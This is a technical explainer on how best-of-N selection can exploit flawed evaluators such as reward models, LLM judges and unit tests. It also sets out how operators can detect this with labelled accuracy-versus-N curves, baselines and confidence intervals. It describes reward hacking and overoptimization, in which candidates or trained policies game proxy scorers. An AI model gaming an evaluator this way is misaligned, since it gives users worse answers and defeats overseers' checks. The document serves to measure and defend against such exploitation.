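# Detecting an exploited evaluator from how selection quality changes with search breadth

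## Why searching harder can pick worse answers

Many AI systems write several answers to the same question and return only one. For example, a language model might draft sixteen solutions to a maths problem, and an automatic scorer, called the evaluator, then picks the one the user sees. The evaluator can be a reward model (a model that has learned from people's comparisons to predict which answers they prefer), a second language model acting as judge, a suite of software tests or a simulator. The simplest scheme is best-of-N, which draws N candidates from a fixed model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. N is the search breadth, the number of candidates the evaluator compares.

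A larger N takes more computing time but needs no retraining, and it usually gives better answers. Sometimes it gives worse ones, because a wider search is also more likely to find an answer that the evaluator mistakenly scores too highly.

Someone who picks a restaurant from a ratings site follows the same procedure. The site is the evaluator, and the star rating is the proxy score. The true quality is how good the meal is, which is what the diner cares about. A reference label is a trusted but costly measurement of true quality, such as a food critic's review. For AI answers, it is typically an expert's check or an exact answer key.

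Suppose the diner compares five hundred restaurants instead of five. The top-rated one probably had some luck with its reviewers, so the meal will be a bit worse than its rating suggests, though still good. Score inflation is the amount by which the winner's proxy score overstates its true quality. But a few restaurants buy fake reviews. A list of five is unlikely to include one, but a list of five hundred very likely will, and that restaurant will rank first. Exploitation occurs when more search raises the proxy score but lowers true quality because the evaluator's errors decide the choice.

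### The optimizer's curse

Inflation occurs with any noisy evaluator, even an unbiased one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes this for business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates' errors average to zero, the recommended option will on average be worth less than its estimate. This is because an option ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its value was overestimated.

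*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the winner, which has the highest estimate, with the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's overestimate, which averages zero.

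In the simplest case that Ben-Haim reproduces from the original 2006 paper, all options are worth exactly zero and the estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten, and all of it is error. Real differences between the options shrink this overestimate, but by less than the 2006 paper reported, because its simulation had an error. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the paper gave an average overestimate of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected to 0.54 in 2007.

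Errors distort selection mainly when they differ between candidates. If a judge overrates every answer to a question by the same amount, it still selects the same answer.

### Inflation with and without harm

Now suppose the candidates differ in true quality, as a language model's answers do. True quality and the evaluator's error are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the proxy score is their sum. Both contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winner's score is quality and half is error. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.18 and an average true quality of 1.09. With 100 candidates, these averages rise to 3.55 and 1.77.

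Inflation has grown from 1.09 to 1.77, but the user still got a better answer. A widening gap between score and quality therefore doesn't prove exploitation.

Halving every score would remove this inflation completely but wouldn't change which candidate is chosen, because the candidates would keep their order. Smith and Winkler propose a similar remedy. They use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the average.

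Exploitation needs a different kind of error. Add to the same model a rare trick answer, one candidate in a thousand, that scores 10 and has a true quality of −2. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

| N | Winner's average score, no trick answers | Its true quality, no trick answers | Its true quality, with trick answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
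| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

Trick answers have little effect at N = 10, where only about 1% of sets contain one, but at N = 1,000 about 63% of sets do, and the evaluator picks a trick answer whenever one is present. Average quality peaks somewhere between N = 50 and N = 100, and by N = 1,000 it has fallen below that of an answer picked at random. Halving the scores doesn't help, because the trick answers still rank highest. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem, because the evaluator badly misjudges only one candidate in a thousand.

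### Four outcomes of more search

As N grows, true quality can keep rising, as it does without the trick answers. It can level off, so that extra candidates bring higher scores but no better answers. It can also peak and then fall. Or it can drop below the quality of a random pick, so the system would do better without the evaluator. That drop can come after a peak or begin with the first extra candidate.

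In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use "inference-time reward hacking" to mean a fall in true quality while the proxy score keeps rising. They call the point where the fall starts the hacking threshold. Their list of possible curves also includes an unusual one, in which true quality falls first and then recovers with more search.

The harmful outcomes look uncommon among real reward models, at least in short searches. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, up to N = 32, in *Whether or Where?*. Four showed clear harm, all on the same code-writing benchmark. One reward model's choices were best at N = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by N = 32. Three others reduced correctness from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. However, a search over 32 candidates gives little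 evidence about rarer flaws, such as the trick answers in the table, which would have almost no effect at that breadth.

### From maths verifiers to scaling laws

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported an early case of accuracy falling as search widened. The OpenAI team collected 8,500 grade-school maths problems and trained a "verifier" to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the verifier learned from labels that recorded only whether each final answer was right. At test time the system returned the solution the verifier ranked highest. With a verifier of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the share of problems solved rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the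 risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search. They used 100 candidates for most of their tests, which captured most of the gain.

Software tests have the same weakness, although they run the code. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that unit tests treat a program as a black box and are less comprehensive than a proof checker, so wrong programs can pass and correct ones can fail. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that when each wrong program that passes carries a penalty, the returns to further sampling quickly shrink and can turn negative. This happens even though each draw is independent of the last, because a few attempts settle the easy tasks, and on the harder ones left over, a program that passes is more likely to be a false positive. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicates a related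 finding on three coding benchmarks, a correlation between a model's accuracy on a single attempt and its rate of false positives.

Cobbe and colleagues could see where quality began to fall because maths problems have answer keys. For open-ended requests, the reference labels are human opinions, and tracing a whole curve takes a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold" reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and selected answers with the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer without human labelling, they could track the gold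 reward however widely they searched.

To put different methods on one axis, they measured how far selection had moved the system's answers away from the original model's. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-N they used the formula

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. It gives 1.40 at N = 10, 3.62 at N = 100 and 5.91 at N = 1,000, so each further factor of ten adds only about 2.3. Nothing about the evaluator enters the formula. A hundred candidates produce the same distance whether an answer key or a badly fooled judge does the choosing.

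The formula is also only an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model that has two equally likely outputs. As N increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The formula is close to the true divergence when the N candidates are unlikely to contain duplicates, as with long written answers, but it can be far too high for yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

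Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves for the gold reward R, measured relative to the original model's average:

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers with high proxy scores, and a model trained this way can learn to exploit the evaluator. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because d grows so slowly with N, the decline can extend over a very wide range of N. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, again invented values, the peak falls near N = 1,400, and the gain doesn't disappear completely until N is near 200 billion.

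Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10. The formula held, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so heavy search degraded their results less. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N both to improve and to over-optimize, so a KL threshold found for one method does not apply to the other.

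Their paper also explains why noise alone is not enough to make true quality fall. When quality and error are independent and both normal, as in the table's first three columns, true quality must rise with the score. The falling curves must therefore come from errors with another distribution, such as a heavy-tailed one, or from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Gao and colleagues think the unfamiliar answers were the main cause. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

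All of this assumes the gold model scores answers correctly. If its scores don't match what people want, a search can exploit the mismatch, and the experiment would record an improvement.

### How the 2026 revision changes the picture

Gao and colleagues had found that more training data made a proxy safer to search against, but the dependence on data was messy and they gave no law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their mathematical model true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the proxy learns from M pairwise comparisons. No selection method that stays within a KL divergence of K can then gain more than

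σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound has two ceilings and the lower one applies. More search lifts the first. Only more data lifts the second, and once that one binds, further search has used up what the comparisons can tell about quality.

They advise letting K grow like log(pM). Since K is roughly log N − 1 for best-of-N, the sensible search breadth grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain they can guarantee stops growing earlier, when N is on the order of √M. So an N that is safe for one reward model may not be safe for another trained on a tenth of the data. More data also raises the ceiling slowly. If every comparison bears on the prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

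They tested the law on Gao and colleagues' design at a larger scale. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Best-of-N then searched up to 8,192 candidates on each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The growth was still slow when noise changed about a third of the labels.

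The new law predicts the height of the peak but not the decline after it. In the mathematical model, if an evaluator scored each answer by its expected quality given all the comparisons, selection quality would level off at the ceiling, because picking the answer with the higher expected quality does no harm on average. A falling curve therefore means that the evaluator's scores differ from expected quality near the top of its ranking. Limited data makes this mismatch more likely, but by itself produces only a plateau.

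### What an operator can see

In each of these experiments, the researchers could check true quality against an answer key or a gold model. The operator of a deployed system usually sees only the proxy scores, which can mislead. In the example with trick answers, the average winning score at N = 100 is 4.16, compared with 3.55 without them, so the selected answers seem better if judged by score alone.

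True quality is also hard to infer from the proxy curve. Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted the proxy scores well, although the gold scores followed a smooth, predictable curve. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing N needs true-quality scores for a sample of answers at least once. Where no such scores exist, they suggest using a language-model judge or a stronger, more expensive reward model instead. This works only to the extent that the second evaluator does not share the first one's mistakes.

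## Measuring selection quality at every N from one labelled pool

An operator can measure true quality before deployment by collecting reference labels for a batch of answers. The result is an accuracy-versus-N curve, which plots the average true quality of the chosen answer against N. Generating and checking new answers for every value of N would be expensive, but one labelled pool gives the whole curve:

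1. Draw K candidates for each test prompt, using the same model and settings as the live system.
2. Score every candidate with the evaluator.
3. Get a reference label for every candidate, from people or checks that don't see the scores.
4. Sort each prompt's candidates by score, so that rank 1 is the lowest and rank K the highest.
5. Apply the formula below for each N from 1 to K, then average the results over prompts.

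For one prompt, the estimate at N is

V(N) = Σ r(j) × C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), summed over ranks j from N to K.

Here r(j) is the reference label at rank j, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The formula gives the average result of drawing N answers from the pool at random and keeping the one with the highest score. There are C(K, N) possible draws, all equally likely. The answer at rank j is kept if it is drawn and the other N − 1 answers all come from the j − 1 ranked below it, which happens in C(j − 1, N − 1) draws. The fraction is therefore the probability that the answer at rank j is kept. Answers with j < N are never kept, because fewer than N − 1 answers rank below them.

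With K = 32 and N = 16, there are about 600 million possible draws, and the formula averages over all of them without simulating any. Gui and colleagues use this estimate and note that it is unbiased for every N up to K, meaning that on average it equals the quality the system would reach with N fresh candidates.

### A worked example

Suppose one prompt has five answers whose labels, from lowest score to highest, are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0. The evaluator ranks both correct answers above two of the wrong ones, but it gives its top score to a wrong answer. The table shows each rank's probability of winning.

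| N | Rank 1 (wrong) | Rank 2 (wrong) | Rank 3 (correct) | Rank 4 (correct) | Rank 5 (wrong) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each estimate is the sum of the two "correct" columns. Quality peaks at N = 2 and reaches zero at N = 5, where the top-ranked answer is always selected.

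Evaluators often give several answers the same score, and the live system then has to pick among them at random. The calculation can match this by replacing each tied answer's label with the average label of its tied group. If the top two answers in the example had tied, both labels would become 0.5, and the values on the curve would be 0.4, 0.55, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.5. A program that left tied answers in the order of the data file would report either 0 or 1 at N = 5, depending on which answer came last.

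The estimate gets noisier as N approaches K. The top-ranked answer has weight N/K, so at N = K the curve depends on a single label per prompt, and it can't extend past K. With K = 256 and N = 64, the top answer has a quarter of the weight and the top 16 together have about 99%, so it helps to draw a pool several times larger than the N planned for deployment.

One pool can test several evaluators because the answers' labels don't depend on which evaluator scores them. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems and 1,319 grade-school ones, then had four reward models score them. Since every model scored the same answers, any difference between the resulting curves comes from the models.

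### Baselines for the plot

A system that gets 60% of its answers right could have an excellent evaluator or a useless one, depending on the candidates. Three baselines help tell these cases apart.

Picking at random gives a flat line at the pool's average label, which is also the value of the evaluator's curve at N = 1. The evaluator's contribution at each N is the height of its curve above this line, which is negative where the curve falls below it.

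Perfect selection always takes the best of the N candidates. With right-or-wrong labels, its accuracy is called pass@N, the probability that at least one of N answers is correct. If c of the K answers are correct, then

pass@N = 1 − C(K − c, N) / C(K, N).

The gap between pass@N and the curve is the share of problems for which the model wrote a correct answer but the evaluator chose a wrong one. No evaluator could close the gap between pass@N and 100%, because the model failed those problems in all N attempts.

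The two baselines together give the share of the possible gain that the evaluator recovers: (chosen − random) / (perfect − random). For the five answers above:

| N | Random pick | Evaluator's choice | Perfect selection | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −33% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −67% |

With many prompts, the recovered share is the ratio of the column averages. Perfect selection keeps improving with N, so the recovered share can shrink while the chosen answers are still getting better. A shrinking share isn't evidence of exploitation unless the chosen answers also get worse.

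Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, returns the most common final answer and needs no evaluator. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed it on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones. Voting on random subsets of the pool gives its accuracy curve without new labels. If the evaluator's curve lies below this one, the system would be more accurate using majority vote. The comparison only works for tasks with short answers that a program can match, which excludes essays.

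Selection with a good evaluator should beat majority vote. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) compares best-of-N with majority vote using Δ, the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most common wrong one. Majority vote needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples to find the correct answer, because it has to distinguish two frequencies. Best-of-N with a perfect scorer needs only about 1/Δ, because one correct candidate is enough. For Δ = 0.1, that is roughly 10 samples instead of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. If a wrong answer is the most common one, more votes make that answer more likely to win, so majority-vote accuracy can also fall as N grows.

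Such agreement on wrong answers is more common in models that reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, turned reasoning on and off in the same models across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. Althoubi also tested confidence-weighted voting in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, but none beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests.

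### Checking that a peak is real

Any noisy curve has a highest point, even if the true curve is flat. Choosing that point after seeing the data brings back the optimizer's curse, this time in the choice of N. An ordinary 95% interval for the drop after the peak doesn't account for this choice, so it raises too many false alarms. With eight independent comparisons and no real differences, at least one interval would exclude zero 34% of the time. Points on one curve share their labels, so the true rate is lower, but still above 5%.

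A simultaneous confidence interval corrects for the search over N. Gui and colleagues use the "max-t" method, which resamples whole prompts, keeping all of a prompt's answers together. For each of 2,000 resamples, they compute the drop from every candidate peak to the largest N and record the biggest deviation from the original estimates, in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these deviations replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96. The resulting wider intervals hold for all the drops at once, including the one the analyst picked because it looked worst.

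Several of their curves peak and then dip, but not every dip passes this test. The reward model Tulu-3 8B, choosing among 256 answers to each competition maths problem, did best at N = 64 and then lost 0.5 percentage points by N = 256. The interval for the drop ran from −1.2 to 2.2, which includes zero, so this peak could easily be noise. When the same model saw only the answers, without the questions, its peak moved to N = 4 and the drop grew to 6.0 points. The interval for that drop, 3.2 to 8.8, excludes zero, so the decline is real.

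A second reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B, peaked at N = 8 when the researchers shuffled the questions among the answers. It then lost 2.3 points. The interval for that loss ran from −0.3 to 4.8, so the data don't establish a decline, but they don't rule out a loss of nearly 5 points. Adding prompts would narrow the interval more than adding answers to the same 500 prompts.

### Correlation across prompts and within them

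Many teams skip the curve and check an evaluator by its correlation with reference labels over a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well this correlation reflects the quality of the answers the evaluator selects. The dataset had 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers from Llama models of two sizes, and the dataset included reference scores. The judge, GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100.

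The judge recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain over a random pick (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%), even though its correlation over all answers was 0.47, which many teams would accept. It chose the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Every model answered some prompts poorly, and both the judge and the reference scored all of those answers low. Such agreement raises the overall correlation but doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Landesberg removed it by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and labels before computing the correlation. This within-prompt correlation was only 0.27.

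The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores. It tied 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, compared with 16% for the reference scores. On 99% of prompts, more than one answer had the top score, which made much of the selection random.

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Within-prompt correlation | Share of gain recovered |
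|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower than the overall correlation for every judge. It doesn't perfectly predict the share of the gain a judge recovers either, since GPT-4.1-mini had a higher within-prompt correlation than Claude Sonnet 4 but recovered less. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the recovered share almost unchanged.

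The choice of candidates matters as much as the choice of metric. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovered share from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers. A test pool should therefore contain the candidates that the live system would compare. Landesberg's main test didn't meet this standard because its candidates came from several models and system prompts. A pilot that drew all four candidates from one model recovered 2.2% of the gain, but it had only 24 prompts.

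Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can break many of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, this cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the recovered share from 21.1% to 61.2%. When separate scoring tied two answers that the reference ranked differently, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. This suggests that the judge could often tell the answers apart, but the coarse scale hid the difference.

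Pairwise judging lost its advantage in a stricter test with four candidates, in which the judge compared all six possible pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% of the gain with pairwise judging and 26.2% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% and 79.8%, respectively. These samples are small, but the results justify testing pairwise judging at the N planned for deployment. A cheaper remedy is to score each answer several times and average the scores. In a 500-prompt pilot, averaging five scores reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

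All of these results are for two or four candidates. A judge that recovers 21% of the gain at N = 4 might recover a larger or smaller share at N = 64, and we would need the full curve to know which.

### When the reference labels are wrong

A confidence interval accounts for the limited number of prompts but not for mistakes in the labels. The worst case is a label that repeats the evaluator's errors. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that when wrong programs can pass the unit tests, more sampling cannot raise true accuracy above a certain limit. An operator who used the same tests to choose and label programs would never see this limit, because every chosen program that passed would count as correct and the curve would match pass@N.

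Answer keys for maths problems are independent of the evaluator, but they check only the final answer. A solution can reach the right number through a guess, a false assumption or two errors that cancel out. This matters to a student who wants to learn the method, but not to someone who needs only the number.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check the reasoning behind correct answers and called the flawed solutions false positives. They tested best-of-N and a vote weighted by reward-model scores on 90 problems from the AIME, a difficult US school competition. They tested two forms of tree search, which build a solution step by step with an evaluator scoring the steps, on 100 somewhat easier competition problems. With all four methods, accuracy generally rose with N whether measured by the answer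 key or by human checking, but human-checked accuracy stayed lower at every N because wider search didn't eliminate false positives.

There were enough false positives to change a comparison between two small models. With best-of-256 on the AIME problems, the first model got 27 right by the answer key (30.0%) and the second got 25 (27.8%). The reasoning was flawed in 7 of the first model's right answers (25.9%) and 4 of the second's (16.0%), which leaves 20 sound solutions for the first and 21 for the second. Counting only sound solutions removes the first model's lead, though a difference of one problem is too small to rank the two. With the weighted vote at N = 64, a newer model that reasons at length had errors in the written solution for only 2 of 69 right answers. The true number may be higher, because many of its solutions left out steps that the checkers needed.

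False positives, which are unsound solutions that reach the correct answer, inflate pass@N more than they inflate the evaluator's best-of-N curve, because pass@N needs only one correct answer among N. Wang and colleagues found a large gap between pass@N and best-of-N when solutions were graded by answer key, and a smaller one after humans checked them. A plot based on answer keys can therefore make an evaluator look worse than it is, because the evaluator loses credit for not choosing unsound solutions.

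An early example is the maths model in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). On average, only about 8% of its right answers were false positives, meaning that the reasoning was faulty. But the estimated rate was 30% among problems where the majority vote failed and exactly one of the 256 attempts was right. Removing false positives lowered the estimate of pass@256 from 84.5% to above 68%.

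*Curing “Miracle Steps” in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a larger gap for a 4-billion-parameter model whose training rewarded only correct final answers. On AIME problems from 2024, pass@1024 was about 58% by the answer key but 26.7% when the reasoning also had to be sound, and the stricter curve flattened near N = 64. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, checked the reasoning. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that human checkers judged sound and accepted 9 of the 304 they judged flawed. Mistaken acceptances matter more as N grows, because each additional attempt is another chance for a flawed solution to be accepted.

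There is reason to expect the share of false positives to grow with N, because Wang and colleagues found more of them on harder problems, and the problems that a system solves only at large N tend to be hard. A constant share would lower the true curve without moving its peak, but a growing share can make a falling curve appear to rise. In an invented example, answer-key accuracy rises from 50% at N = 1 to 55% at N = 64, while the share of right answers with flawed reasoning grows from 10% to 25%. Sound solutions then fall from 45% to about 41%. Where the reasoning matters, people should therefore check a sample of the chosen answers at both small and large N.

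## What a rising, flat or falling curve says about the evaluator

The labels used to compute an accuracy-versus-N curve can also show where in the evaluator's ranking its mistakes lie. Their location matters because a wider search picks from a higher and narrower part of the ranking.

Each candidate has a quantile u, the fraction of the model's answers to the same prompt that the evaluator scores lower. The rank-quality curve, Q(u), is the average true quality of candidates at quantile u. If the evaluator is useless, Q is flat, because high-ranked answers are no better than low-ranked ones. If it is good, Q rises throughout. If it is exploitable, Q may rise over most of the ranking and then fall near the top. Averaging the labels in a labelled pool at each rank across prompts gives an estimate of Q.

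### From the ranking to the curve

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest quantile. If there are no ties, the quantiles of randomly drawn answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each candidate falls below u with probability u. All N fall below it with probability u^N, which is therefore the probability that the winner does. The derivative, N u^(N−1), is the probability density of the winner's quantile. Averaging Q with these weights gives the average quality of the chosen answer:

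V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The previous section's estimate from a labelled pool is the finite version of this formula. Khalaf and colleagues used the formula to study where quality peaks, and Gui and colleagues based an audit of reward models on it.

At N = 1 all quantiles have equal weight, so V(1) is the average quality of the model's answers. As N grows, the weight moves towards the top. With 100 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of the ranking about 63% of the time and from the top 3% about 95% of the time. In general, V(N) depends mainly on about the top 1/N of the ranking. Most accuracy measures average over the whole ranking, so this part has little effect on them.

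### Flaws too rare to see

Suppose an evaluator has a flaw that affects only the top fraction δ of its ranking. The flaw can change the result only when the winner comes from that fraction, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N. This is about Nδ when Nδ is small, so the flaw is very hard to detect until N is about 1/δ. The trick answers in the first section, which made up one candidate in a thousand, followed this pattern.

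A curve that rises up to N = 100 puts almost no limit on how selection quality could change at larger N. Gui and colleagues prove that for any evaluator and any tested range, another evaluator could have a nearly identical curve over that range and then fall back to the quality of a random pick at larger N. Labelling more prompts makes small changes easier to detect, but it can't rule out an even rarer flaw.

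Accuracy at a tested N gives a weak lower bound on accuracy beyond the tested range. If we split 2N candidates into two groups of N, the overall winner must also win its group, so the chance that it is wrong is at most twice the chance at N. If accuracy is 98% at N = 100, it must be at least 96% at N = 200 and at least 80% at N = 1,000. If accuracy is only 60% at N = 100, the bound drops to 20% at N = 200 and disappears at N = 250. The bound limits how suddenly the curve can fall, but it doesn't show that the curve will keep rising.

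### How often a curve can turn

An extra candidate changes the choice only if it outscores the current winner. The selection then jumps from a lower quantile to a higher one, and average quality changes by however much Q rises or falls in between. The jump crosses a given level u if the first N candidates all lie below u and the new one lies above it, which has probability u^N (1 − u). Adding up all the rises and falls in Q with these weights gives

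V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

Because the weights are never negative, an extra candidate never lowers average quality if Q never falls. So if the accuracy-versus-N curve falls, Q must fall somewhere. The weights are largest near u = N/(N + 1). Q can dip slightly without the curve falling, because rises elsewhere in the ranking can outweigh the dip.

Khalaf and colleagues claim in their main theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", that V(N) has at most one turning point, whatever the true quality looks like. Despite its name, the theorem allows V(N) to rise without ever falling. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker statement, that V(N) has no more turning points than Q.

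The two statements conflict when Q turns more than once. Consider an invented evaluator with this ranking:

| Part of the ranking | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| Bottom 80% | 0.5 |
| Next 15% | 0.8 |
| Next 4.95% | 0.1 |
| Top 0.05% | 1.0 |

Q rises, falls and rises again. The integral gives V(N) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9995^N + 0.7 × 0.95^N − 0.3 × 0.8^N, which has these values:

| N | 1 | 4 | 6 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
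|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(N) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

Quality peaks at N = 4, falls to its lowest point near N = 86 and then climbs almost to 1. The curve turns twice, so the claim that it turns only once is false in general.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Khalaf and colleagues write the slope of the curve as an average of true quality multiplied by a factor that depends on N. They then apply a theorem that limits how often such averages can change sign, but the theorem requires the function being averaged to stay the same as N changes, and theirs doesn't. The proof by Gui and colleagues avoids this because it works with the rises and falls of Q, which don't depend on N.

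The one-turn rule holds when Q has a single peak, which may be common. An operator can then stop at the first N where an extra candidate no longer helps. But averaging over prompts can create extra turns. If Q peaks early on easy prompts and late on hard ones, the average curve can have two peaks even though each prompt's curve has only one.

### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune is the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose for choosing N from a labelled sample of answers. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and then solves

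∫ Q(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

The left side is the slope of V(N) when N can be fractional. A slightly wider search makes answers above the quantile e^(−1/N) (about 0.905 at N = 10) more likely to win and answers below it less likely. The equation holds when the gain from answers above this quantile cancels the loss from answers below it. HedgeTune finds the solution numerically and rounds it to a whole number.

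The slope is also zero at the bottom of a dip. In the invented example, a solver that started with the range from N = 10 to N = 1,000 would return N = 86, the worst choice, so plotting the whole curve is a useful check. For best-of-N, the labelled pool already gives V(N) at every N up to its size, so an operator can find the peak without HedgeTune.

The method is more useful for soft best-of-N, which picks one of n candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). All candidates are equally likely when λ is 0, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. HedgeTune searches for the λ at which quality and rank are uncorrelated among the answers soft best-of-N selects.

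Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the proxy score equal to true quality except at the top of the ranking, where higher proxy scores meant lower quality. With the top 5% reversed, the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N once n reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where quality peaked and then fell, tuning λ reached the peak value without the later decline. Where the proxy disagreed with the larger model from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

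### What a very high score means

Whether Q falls near the top depends on the kind of errors the evaluator makes. Suppose the score is the true quality plus a random error, and quality has an upper limit. An extremely high score could come from a good answer with a large error or from a bad answer with an even larger one. Such a score is informative only if the larger error is much rarer.

For example, suppose half the answers are correct, with quality 1, and the rest are wrong, with quality 0. The table shows the probability that an answer with a given score is correct, for four kinds of error.

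| Error | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 71% | 60% | 51% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones | 67% | 14% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

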